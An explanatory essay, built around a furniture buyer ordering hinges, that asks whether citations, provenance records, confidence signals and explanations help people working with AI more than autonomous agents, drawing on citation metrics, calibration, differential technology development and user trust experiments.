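# Whether citations, provenance displays and uncertainty signals serve people more than autonomous agents

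## Citations, provenance records, confidence signals and explanations

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of text. The finished text doesn't show which statements came from a document and which came from general patterns in the training data. Companies that sell products built on these models therefore add other software, prompts and tools, together called scaffolding. Part of the scaffolding is meant to help people check the work, including links to sources, quoted passages, records of where information came from, confidence levels and written reasons.

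The products come in two broad forms. In augmentation, the AI improves what a person decides or produces, and the person still judges the result. The other form is the agent, a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions using tools, with little or no human input between steps. Whether the checking components help people working with AI more than agents working alone depends a good deal on what each component consists of, and one small example can show all of them.

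Suppose a buyer at a furniture factory asks an assistant about a hinge supplier's delivery terms. The software searches the company's files and passes the supply contract to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model writes that delivery takes ten working days and adds a link to clause 7. The buyer clicks the link, reads the clause and places the order. If the factory uses an agent instead, the same model produces the same sentence, but nobody reads it. The agent works out the latest safe order date, fills in the supplier's form and submits it.

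### Citations, quotations and provenance

A citation links a statement in the output to a source said to support it, here clause 7. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) distinguishes citation from attribution, the broader practice of linking generated text to its sources, and from quotation, which puts an excerpt from the source into the answer. The citation can appear directly after the claim, within the sentence ("under clause 7, delivery takes ...") or in a list at the end. Some systems instead shade the words of the answer and the matching words of the contract. A link after each claim lets the buyer check claim by claim, while a quotation or shading takes her straight to the relevant line.

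When the software attaches a citation probably matters more than how the citation looks. In what Schreieder and colleagues call post-retrieval attribution, the model has the contract's text in its input when it writes the answer. In post-generation attribution, the model writes the answer first and the software then searches for a document that fits, but the buyer sees the same link in both cases.

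A provenance record is stored data on where a piece of information came from and which steps it passed through. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, defines provenance in *PROV-DM* as information about the things, activities and people involved in making a piece of data, which can help someone judge how far to trust it. W3C's *PROV Primer* describes provenance records as metadata (data about other data) with uses such as checking that a process met its requirements and reproducing how something was made.

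For the ordering agent, the record would hold the search, the version of the contract it returned, the sentence about ten working days and the date the agent typed into the form. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents this kind of run as a graph and labels each link by how it came to exist. An "instrumented" link is one that the running software logged itself, for instance that it handed clause 7 to the model. An "inferred" link is a later judgment by a person or another model, for instance that clause 7 supports "ten working days". A "declared" link is the agent's own report, such as a generated citation, and the paper rates this type as the weakest of the three. The paper also points out that even a very detailed log cannot establish that a clause backs a claim, because that takes a judgment about what both of them mean.

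### Confidence signals and explanations

A confidence signal is any estimate, made inside or outside the model, of how likely an output or action is to be right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to get one. The method that needs the least computation is to ask the model how sure it is, and it writes something like "90% sure". Software can also ask the model a question about delivery time ten times and count how many answers agree, treating "ten working days" and "two working weeks" as the same answer. This takes about ten times as much computation, but both methods need only the model's text. A developer with deeper access can use the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, or train a small classifier (a "probe") on the model's internal activity to predict errors. These signals can disagree, and the stated percentage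 is generated text like the rest of the model's answer.

An explanation is text that gives reasons for an answer, whether or not those reasons produced it. The assistant might add that clause 7 covers standard orders, that hinges are a standard order, and that the ten-day term therefore applies. If the model writes such steps before the answer, researchers call them a chain of thought. The steps then become part of the input from which the model produces the rest, so they may influence the answer, or they may be a plausible account of an answer the model reached another way. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) treats citations that a model writes together with its answer as a kind of self-explanation, which likewise may not reflect how the model produced the answer.

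### What the person sees and what the software keeps

Most of these components have a visible layer and underlying data. A confidence display is a confidence signal shown to a person as a number, a label, a highlight or hedged wording. A provenance display is the part of the provenance record that the user sees. Suppose the assistant shades "ten working days" in yellow because the underlying confidence score is 0.62. The shading is meant to guard the buyer against overreliance, which is accepting an AI output that is wrong. It does nothing for the ordering agent, though the score itself might be quite useful to that agent.

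Ordinary commercial software can separate the record of a source from its display. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers developers a web search tool that by default returns a record for each web address it cites, a data object containing the address, title and location of the source. The documentation separately requires developers who show web results to end users to display the citations as clearly visible, clickable links. A program with no end users could work from the data object alone.

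Citations can exist without being displayed. Schreieder and colleagues sort methods by "citation visibility", meaning whether citations appear in the final response or only in an intermediate text that the user never sees. The agent could keep the link to clause 7 only in its notes to itself.

### Counting good citations

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures for systems that answer questions with citations. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they belong to.

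Suppose the assistant summarises the supply contract in ten claims. Eight of them carry one citation each, and the buyer reads the cited clauses and finds that six support their claims. Recall, the share of claims that are supported, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision, the share of citations that support their claims, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Liu and colleagues combine the two into a single score with the harmonic mean, which is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

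Catching a bad system requires measuring both recall and precision. An assistant that attached every clause in the contract to every claim could score well on recall and terribly on precision. One that correctly cited a single claim and left the other nine uncited would have perfect precision but only 10% recall. Liu and colleagues also count citations as good when each supports part of a claim and together they support all of it. If a claim covers both delivery time and freight costs, for example, they accept citations to clause 7 for the time and clause 9 for the freight. They hold that every statement about the outside world needs a source, even one that looks obvious, because it may not be obvious to every reader.

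Precision and recall both concern citation correctness, meaning whether the cited source supports the statement. Citation faithfulness concerns whether the model actually relied on that source to produce the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it is correct, the system retrieved the cited document, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for Germany's capital, which can produce "Berlin" from its training alone and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. The citation is correct and looks identical to one from a model that took the answer from the document. They call this post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, say that the answer comes first and the citation is added afterwards, to a passage that looks similar enough.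 Post-generation attribution can hardly avoid this order, and Wallat and colleagues class such citations as unfaithful by design.

Ten working days is a common delivery term, so the same thing could easily happen with the hinges. The buyer who clicks through to clause 7 finds that it supports the answer. If the supplier then amends the clause to fifteen days, a model that had relied on the clause writes fifteen, but one that had not may well write ten again and link to a clause that contradicts it. The buyer can catch this by reading the clause, but the agent submits the order on the wrong date unless some other part of its software compares the answer with the clause. Reading is enough to test correctness, but testing faithfulness requires changing the source and running the model again, or looking inside the model.

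### Calibration

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Miscalibration is usually measured by expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups (bins) by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its share of the answers. The following example uses 100 invented answers about delivery terms.

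| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 points. The assistant is overconfident when it states 90% and underconfident when it states 70%.

The choice of groups can change the measured error, and Lin and colleagues warn that it can even change which of two methods looks better. Pooling the 90% and 70% rows above gives an average confidence of 82.5% and an accuracy of 80%. Overconfidence in one row offsets underconfidence in the other, so the error for the whole set falls from 8 points to 2 even though the answers are the same.

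A confidence signal can have low calibration error and still not be useful. The assistant got 74 of the 100 answers right, so a system that labeled every answer "74%" would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but the buyer couldn't use those labels to decide which answers to check. For that, the signal has to distinguish likely mistakes from the other answers, which researchers measure separately from calibration.

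An agent takes several steps to place an order, and multiplying the confidence of each step can give the wrong confidence for the whole order, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin-toss example. In the hinge example, the agent reads the delivery term and then calculates the order date. Both steps are right if the search returned the current contract and wrong if it returned an old one, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A confidence of 50% in each step is therefore perfectly calibrated, but multiplying gives 25% when the true chance of a correct order is 50%. If each step instead succeeded only when the other failed, the product would still be 25%, but the true chance would be zero.

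### Ablation, reinforcement learning and model judges

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component and measures what changes. A researcher could run the ordering agent on 200 orders, run it again without the citations, and compare the number of wrong orders. If the number doesn't change, that is evidence that the citations did little to help the agent on those orders, though they might still help a buyer.

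In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. For the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan study, the reward comes from checking the final answer. Developers can also reward sound citations or well-calibrated confidence.

A language-model judge is a model that grades another model's output in place of a human reader. It might receive clause 7 and the sentence about ten working days and decide whether the clause supports the sentence. The verdict is still a judgment, so it needs a threshold for "supports" set in advance and a report of how well different graders agree, as Wang and colleagues argue for both human and machine graders.

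### Discard, ignore, repurpose

When a developer builds an agent out of scaffolding made for people, a component can meet one of three fates.

An agent can discard a component, such as a citation, and work without it. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, presents citations as a way for readers to verify a response, and it includes sample code that removes the citation markers and returns the remaining text. A developer building an ordering agent could use similar code to pass on "ten working days" without the citation.

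"Ignore" means that the component is present but has no effect on behaviour. Clause 7 is in the agent's input, and the log shows that the software put it there, but the order would have been the same without it. Wang and colleagues call this a "use" link without a "depend-on" link. The software can log a "use" link, but someone has to remove or change the clause and rerun the step to establish a "depend-on" link, so the log alone can't distinguish an ignored clause from one that decided the order.

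Repurpose means that the agent uses the component for something other than informing a person. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Han and colleagues (2024) in which an agent answers directly if its confidence is above a set threshold and otherwise uses its tools to get more information. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the ordering agent, whose score was 0.62, would check the contract again or query the supplier's system before submitting anything. The agent would use the score to choose its next step, and the yellow shading based on that score would be gone.

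## The argument that these components favour human judgment

### Why a person needs something to check

The argument starts with the buyer's shortage of time. Suppose the supply contract is forty pages long and she has thirty orders to place that day. If the assistant answers "ten working days" without a citation, she can accept the answer or search the contract herself, which is roughly the work she wanted the assistant to save her. With a link to clause 7, she can check the answer in perhaps half a minute.

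She also can't see how the model arrived at its answer. If a colleague had read the contract for her, she could ask him where he found the delivery term, and she would know from past orders how careful he is. A language model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so she needs something outside the answer to check it against.

Years before today's assistants existed, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished between a "tool" and an "agent" in a passage that the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In Karnofsky's account, both calculate which action would score best on some measure. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. Citation links, confidence displays and explanations mostly belong to the summary,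 which a developer can leave out of an agent without preventing it from, say, placing an order with a supplier.

It seems to follow that money spent on making output easier to check helps people more than it helps agents. This reasoning is incomplete, because an agent that can act without showing its grounds might still act better if it used them, and the premises about the buyer's time and her view of the model don't establish how much better.

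### Where the argument comes from

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that governments probably can't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but can affect how fast it arrives and what arrives before it. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. For example, he wanted vaccines and protective gear to come early and biological weapons to come as late as possible. He considered developments that help offence and defence equally to be neutral for security, at least when they aren't made by a particularly responsible country. By the same logic, a component that helped people and agents equally would be neutral between them.

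Bostrom included intelligence augmentation among the technologies he thought worth promoting, but he also included superintelligence, because a machine far more capable than people could help with other dangers. His paper therefore offers a way to compare technologies by their effects on one another, but only weak support for the view that AI-assisted people should stay ahead of AI working alone.

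Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), they called for "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". They wanted funders to advance defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes ahead of the technologies that create the risk. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-Sensitive Innovation* (2024), renamed the principle but kept its two practical conditions, which are that someone must foresee what a technology will do and someone must be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible.

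In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that builds on the 2022 paper, Anders Sandberg describes a safety technology as one that modifies another technology to reduce its harm. His example is carbon capture at a fossil-fuel power plant. A citation display fits this description reasonably well, because a developer adds it to a language model so that people can catch more of the model's errors.

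Ought, the non-profit that created the research assistant Elicit, came closer to the components themselves. Ought's *The Spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways of supervising an AI system. Developers who supervise outcomes adjust the whole system according to how well its final results score. Developers who supervise process judge each step by whether it is a sensible thing to do. Ought's example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person:

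1. The system clarifies the question and searches for papers.
2. For each paper, it asks whether the people studied resemble this person, whether the study is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable.
3. It discards the papers that fail any of these tests and summarises the rest.
4. If no papers are left, it loosens the question and searches again.

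A person can check the answer at every step, just as the buyer can check clause 7. Ought proposed building question-answering systems in a similar way, with separately trained models that write search queries, pick out relevant extracts and condense long answers.

Ought expected "better differential capabilities" from this approach because feedback arrives much faster for some tasks than for others. A video company learns within hours whether a recommendation kept people watching, but nobody learns that quickly whether a thirty-year forecast or a vaccine policy was right. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will get good at holding attention and winning short conversations before it gets good at long-range planning. Breaking long tasks into short steps that people can judge would help AI keep improving in areas where feedback is slow.

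But this compares kinds of task, and the argument about citations depends on a comparison between kinds of user. An agent with legible steps would fit the good future that Ought described, which has many AI systems whose parts people could in principle understand, in an economy where much of the activity happens without a person in the loop.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the most direct case for tools that help people reason. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) urges people to speed up applications such as forecasting and fact-checking, so that they are ready before the dangers they could help with arise. It suggests building better user interfaces in advance, so that people can use a new capability as soon as models have it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), published nine months later, is more concrete. It describes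 "provenance tracing", in which a reader taps on a claim in a news article or an AI answer and sees the chain of citations behind it, the original data, the assumptions and a reliability score for each link. It also proposes a smaller product, a button that checks whether a cited paper supports a sentence and shows the quotation alongside.

Forethought also hopes these tools would put pressure on AI companies. If readers put little trust in AI output without sources, companies would have a reason to make their output easier to audit. Like Ought, Forethought doesn't compare the benefit to a person with the benefit to an agent, though the case for favouring citations over ordinary AI progress depends on that comparison.

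### A simple model of the two gains

Let H be the gain to a person using the tool and A the gain to an agent, from the same spending. For the furniture factory, both could be measured in extra correct orders per 100. An investment is differential if its H/A is higher than that of general work to make the underlying model more capable. All the figures below are invented.

| Investment | H | A | H/A |
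|---|---|---|---|
| General model improvement | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Citation display | 3 | 0 | No finite value |
| Training that rewards sound citations | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

General improvement helps the agent more in this example because the buyer was already catching some of the old model's mistakes, while the agent had nobody to catch them. The citation display helps only the buyer, so A is zero and the ratio has no finite value, but any gain to people with no gain to agents counts as differential.

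Citation-based training counts as differential because its ratio of 0.75 exceeds 0.5, yet it gives the agent four more correct orders and the buyer only three. If the two had started level, the agent would now be one order ahead, compared with four under general improvement. A component can therefore be differential in this sense and still make agents stronger, even stronger than the people.

How much this matters depends on how much one minds stronger agents. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Forethought researchers Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) discuss a related worry, that speeding up a useful application might also speed up AI in general. They expect this effect to be very small for applications far from core AI research, such as negotiation tools. Where the effect is larger and harmful, they would weigh the harm against the benefit of having the application sooner.

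The model can include the harm done by agent gains. Suppose each point of agent gain does as much harm as w points of human gain do good. An investment with human gain H and agent gain A then has a net value of H − wA, which is positive when w is below the ratio H/A. That threshold is 0.5 for general improvement and 0.75 for citation-based training. At w = 0.6, the net value is 4 − 4.8 = −0.8 for general improvement and 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 for citation-based training. At w = 1, citation-based training falls to −1, and only the display still has a positive net value.

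Someone who sees no harm in stronger agents would set w at zero. General improvement then comes out ahead, 4 to 3, even though it has the lowest ratio in the table. The argument for differential investment therefore depends on a premise about agents as well as one about citations, and evidence about how well citations work can't establish the premise about agents.

### Agents can use the same signals

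The zero in the display row is probably the easiest number to dispute, because a developer who builds a citation display usually has to build the data underneath it, and agents can use that data too. An ordering agent could use the confidence score behind the buyer's yellow shading to decide when to consult the contract again, as in the method by Han and colleagues.

Provenance tracing, as Forethought proposes it, would attach machine-readable information to each claim. Forethought expects its "real power" to come from other applications built on top of it, and one of the first it suggests is supplying reliable knowledge to retrieval-based AI models. It also anticipates that AI systems may one day navigate information on people's behalf. Funding provenance tracing to help readers would therefore also give agents better material.

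Gwern gives a more general reason to expect reuse. He argues that an agent whose only action is communicating is a tool, so an agent can in principle do anything a tool can do and sometimes more, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. If he is right, any information that improves the tool's calculation can improve the agent's too. But his argument covers only the calculation, so it gives no reason to think that an agent benefits from yellow shading.

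Reuse can also hurt the person. Ought warns that when developers train a whole system on one final score, the parts tend to lose their separate meanings. Its example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One part of MuZero looks like a model of how the game unfolds, but because training adjusted all the parts together to increase reward, that part need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret. Citations inside an agent trained only on completed orders might lose their meaning in the same way. They could keep influencing what the agent does while becoming worse guides to the contract, so that A rises and H falls.

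The best reply is that the two users face different constraints. A pointer to clause 7 saves the buyer from reading forty pages. It may save an agent much less, because a developer can have the agent process all forty pages again for a modest computing cost. On this view, A is above zero but still well below H. The reply is weaker for confidence scores, because an agent can't estimate its own errors well just by reading more of the contract.

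To test this, researchers would have to remove the same component from people's work and from agents' work. For example, human buyers would handle 200 orders with citations and 200 comparable orders without them, and agents would do the same. Separate experiments on people and agents can estimate H and A, but those estimates give the ratio only if the tasks and scoring match. Testing the visible display separately from the data behind it would also help.

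### Trust without checking

The value of H can also be disputed, because a buyer who treats the presence of a link as proof may accept more wrong answers than she did before. A designer can best address this by making the check almost effortless, for instance by printing the relevant line of clause 7 beside the answer. Forethought accepts that most people won't seek out such tools, and expects much of the benefit to come indirectly, because writers who know that somebody can check them have less reason to mislead. The most direct evidence about the buyer comes from experiments that give people wrong answers with convincing citations and count how many they accept.

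### Checking can lead to delegation

Suppose the buyer opens every link for six months, finds that 297 of 300 answers match the contract, and then switches on automatic ordering. The citation display hasn't made the agent any better at placing orders, so A is still zero, but the agent now places orders that she used to place. H and A measure only how well each does the work, so the model omits this change in who does it.

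Gwern describes a simpler version of the process, in which people check a tool's answers less as they use and trust it more. He also thinks strong economic pressure has the same effect, whatever any one user decides. His argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step takes. If a person's oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading system, for example, perfecting the rest can at most double its speed. As the AI improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, and the firm gains more by removing them.

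Gwern's main example of how this can unfold is advanced chess, in which people play with help from chess programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch tactical errors. Within a few years, players who weren't grandmasters let the program do most of the playing and picked from its suggested moves. By about 2007, as Gwern tells it, wins increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as a mouse slip, and people later moved mostly to preparing openings. Players could see the program's suggestions throughout, which helped for a while but didn't keep their judgment valuable once the programs were good enough.

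Gwern also expects agents to become better than pure advisers even at giving advice, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult outside sources should learn more efficiently than one that can't. If so, a firm that kept its AI as a pure adviser would make slower decisions and get worse advice. He allows that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but he expects the pressure for it to remain.

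Checkable records may make the change easier to accept. Gwern gives the example of American military drones. Officials had insisted that they would never use fully autonomous weapons, but by 2019, he writes, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. A factory could do the same by letting the agent order hinges all week and having the buyer check the provenance records on Friday. The records would still serve the buyer, but she would see a wrong order only after the supplier had received it.

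Amdahl's law also supports a reply, however. Suppose an order takes ten minutes, two for the assistant and eight for the buyer's checking. A faster model can save at most two minutes, while a citation link that cuts her checking to three minutes saves five. The link also reduces the time that removing the buyer would save, from eight minutes per order to three. These figures are invented too, but they show that a good display can weaken the economic reason for removing the person, even as it builds the trust that would make removing her feel safe.

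How quickly results come in also matters. Anyone can see who won a chess game, so players soon learned when the human was a liability. The results of a thirty-year forecast will come too late to help decide whether an agent should make the next one. In the kind of work Ought cares about, people may need to keep inspecting the reasoning for much longer because they have little else to go on. The hinge order is closer to chess, since the factory finds out within weeks whether the hinges arrived.

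Delegation is sometimes justified. A buyer who hands ordering over to an agent after checking 300 of its answers has better grounds than one who does so after watching a sales demonstration, and her checks could also have shown that she should keep the work herself. The harder problem is that her evidence dates from when she was still reading the contract. If the supplier changes a clause the week after she stops, the agent's past accuracy won't reveal the change.

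Evidence on delegation would have to come from people at work over months. A company could give citation displays to randomly chosen teams, then compare how many tasks teams with and without the displays hand to agents and how often they turn off approval steps. It would also need to check whether teams delegate the tasks that the AI does well. A single-session experiment in which people answer questions with an assistant can measure reliance, but it can't show people gradually handing over parts of their jobs.

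### Firms might build these features anyway

Customers like to check things, and OpenAI's web search tool already comes with citation data. If companies will build these components anyway, funding from a foundation or government may change very little.

Forethought finds it hard to imagine that outside effort could bring a key application forward by decades. For applications with obvious commercial value, it thinks the gain may be only a few weeks or months. It is more hopeful about applications that are hard to envision or that the market rewards poorly, which outside effort might bring forward by many months or even years.

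Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several ways outside money can be wasted. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, they may respond to a grant by doing less of the same work themselves, or automation may soon make the work so cheap that anyone could repeat it. The second possibility can do more than waste the money, as the earlier invented figures show.

Suppose a foundation pays for a citation display that a firm would have built with its own money with probability c. If the firm would have built it, the grant frees the firm's money, and the firm spends that money on general model improvement. On average the grant then adds 1 − c units of citation display and c units of general improvement. The gains are:

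- H = 3(1 − c) + 4c = 3 + c
- A = 0(1 − c) + 8c = 8c

If the firm would never have built the display, c is 0 and the grant yields 3 for people and nothing for agents. If c is 0.5, it yields 3.5 for people and 4 for agents. If c is 1, it yields 4 and 8, the same as general model improvement, because the foundation would nominally fund a citation display but actually contribute a more capable model. If the firm instead paid the freed money to shareholders, agents would gain nothing and the gain to people would be 3(1 − c).

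Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that a short head start can matter when AI is changing quickly. Sandberg similarly argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters in the long run, even if Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is true and people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows, provided development doesn't stop. He suggests that people could have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World if they had developed vaccines before they began long sea voyages. He adds that early technologies can set standards and shape the rules for later ones. If buyers come to expect a source for every claim before agents take over ordering, the makers of agents might have to keep good provenance records. That is a hopeful guess, but it gives a funder some reason to care about a one-year lead.

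A funder can also look for work that customers don't reward, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt advise. A company has a clear reason to add clickable links, which customers can see, but less reason to test whether the model relied on the linked source, because a faithful citation looks the same as a post-rationalised one. Cost can also hold firms back. Forethought estimates that software which checks everything a person reads for misleading rhetoric, including misused citations, might process 3 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models handle) per hour of reading. At late-2025 prices, each hour would cost at least a dollar and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, too much for most people to run the software all the time.

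Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's advice on what lasts is harder to reconcile with the argument. They warn that fast-changing models can make tools obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. They therefore prefer general resources, such as carefully chosen datasets, to scaffolding built for one model. A dataset that matches claims with supporting passages could well outlast any particular citation display, but developers can also use it to train agents. The longest-lasting investments may therefore be the ones with the highest A.

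Testing this objection would require evidence about companies' behaviour, since user experiments can't show what a firm would have built without outside support. Researchers could compare products that received support with similar products that didn't, and measure how long any lead in citation quality lasted. They would also need to know how the firms' own budgets changed after the support arrived. Otherwise, a funder couldn't tell whether a grant paid for a better citation display or freed the firm's own money for its next model.

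## Experiments on people who see sources, confidence and explanations

The earlier model used a guess that a citation display gives people three extra correct orders per 100. Experiments could replace that guess with a measurement, but most don't count correct decisions. Some measure people's reported trust in an answer, some record whether people open the sources, and only a few score people's final decisions. These measures can easily give different results. The furniture buyer may trust the ten-day delivery term because there is a link beside it, never click the link, and still order on the right date because the answer happened to be right.

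### Trust in answers with good and bad sources

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the software cut them to three sentences. Participants saw either no citations, one per answer or five. The citations were small numbers that revealed a web address when hovered over. Some participants saw post-generation citations, whose addresses came from a web search on the text of the finished answer. For others, the software picked addresses at random from those it had found for other people's questions. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

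Answers with citations got higher ratings than answers without, and five citations did no better than one. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the detailed results support a weaker claim. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When people had checked a random citation, mean trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random citations seem to raise trust mainly among people who don't look at them.

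Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.77%, although checking only required moving the mouse. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. Those who checked also reported lower trust, which Ding and colleagues connect to the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. Because participants chose when to check, the experiment can't show whether doubtful people checked more or people became doubtful after finding a poor source.

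*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger, preregistered experiment with 4,927 participants, a representative sample of American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. The wording of each answer stayed the same across conditions, so any difference in trust came from what surrounded it. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and whether they would share it with a friend.

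Reference links raised trust and willingness to share. Some of the links were invented, broken or otherwise invalid, but the researchers found no difference in trust between answers with these links and answers with valid ones. The effect of links was stronger among people without a college degree and people outside technology jobs. Links raised trust significantly for the queries on inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six.

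The links also led people to click more and spend more time on the answers, which suggests that links don't simply reassure people and stop them from looking further. But the extra clicking evidently wasn't enough to make participants trust valid links more than invalid ones. Ding and colleagues did find that random citations reduced trust, perhaps because people can see at a glance that an address is about an unrelated subject, but may have to open an invented but plausible link to discover the problem.

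Neither experiment shows whether sources improve decisions. Several of Li and Aral's queries concern disputed policies, which may have no agreed answer to score against.

### Sources and correct answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, scored 308 American adults' answers to eight factual questions. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether or not more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so participants had good reason to rely on "Theta", a fictional AI assistant. Theta was right on four of the eight questions. Its answers came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and sources once.

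The sources were real web pages that mostly gave accurate information. Participants could open them but had agreed not to search the web themselves, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. The table gives the share of correct final answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Its last two columns average the results for Theta's right and wrong answers.

| What participants saw | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Correct overall | Minutes per question |
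|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 0.97 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 1.07 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 1.32 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 1.37 |

Sources on their own added about eight correct answers per 100 and roughly 20 seconds per question. This gives an estimate of H, the human gain in the earlier model, but only for one kind of question and an assistant that was wrong half the time. Most of the gain came from Theta's wrong answers, where overreliance fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. The rise in reliance on its right answers wasn't among the reported statistically significant effects. The difference between the two shifts was significant, however, so sources seem to have made people more selective as well as changing how much they trusted Theta.

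Even after the fall to 68.2%, people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong and people opened a source, 37.0% of their final answers were correct, compared with 24.2% when they left the sources closed. Opening sources roughly doubled the time per question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes. Again, people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

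People who opened sources still got most of these questions wrong. They had to find the relevant sentence on a web page and sometimes do a calculation with it, and some probably gave up or skimmed. The sources also made participants more confident than their results justified. On the questions that Theta got wrong, average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale when sources appeared without an explanation, although 68% of those final answers were incorrect.

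### Explanations that people can verify

Explanations, by contrast, made participants more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. When the answer was wrong and already had sources, adding an explanation reduced participants' accuracy from 31.8% to 23.1%. A fluent explanation may make readers feel they have already seen the evidence.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves, however. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants could use those numbers to reject the answer without opening anything. They accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This comparison is weaker than the others in the experiment because the contradictions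 arose naturally, in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so something else about those three questions could account for part of the difference.

The result fits the argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The argument applies to older AI systems as well as language models. Fok and Weld's standard is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This standard is demanding because people can improve a lot by simply deferring to an AI that is better than they are, and that improvement alone doesn't meet it.

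Their main example is a maze. An AI states whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and a person makes the final decision. If the AI answers only "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which takes far less work. Fok reports that a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues found complementary performance with such highlighted paths.

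Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take enormous effort but checking a proposed one is quick. They contrast it with explanations that highlight the words or facts that most influenced a model's prediction. If a model labels a film review positive and highlights the enthusiastic opening, the highlights may accurately describe the model's behaviour and still mislead a reader who doesn't reach the damning last line. Highlighting "born in Ulm" in a trusted biography, however, is enough to establish where Einstein was born.

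To support the argument, they sort 29 published results. In 21, the explanation didn't enable verification and there was no complementary performance. In five, the explanation enabled verification and there was complementary performance. The other three had complementary performance without an explanation that enabled verification, but people in those experiments did as well when they saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores.

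The pattern may look neater than it really is. Fok and Weld classified results that other researchers had already published, and knowing the outcomes could have influenced their decisions about whether an explanation "enables verification", which is partly a matter of judgment. The tasks also differ in many other ways. Nobody can verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, whatever the explanation, because the event hasn't happened yet.

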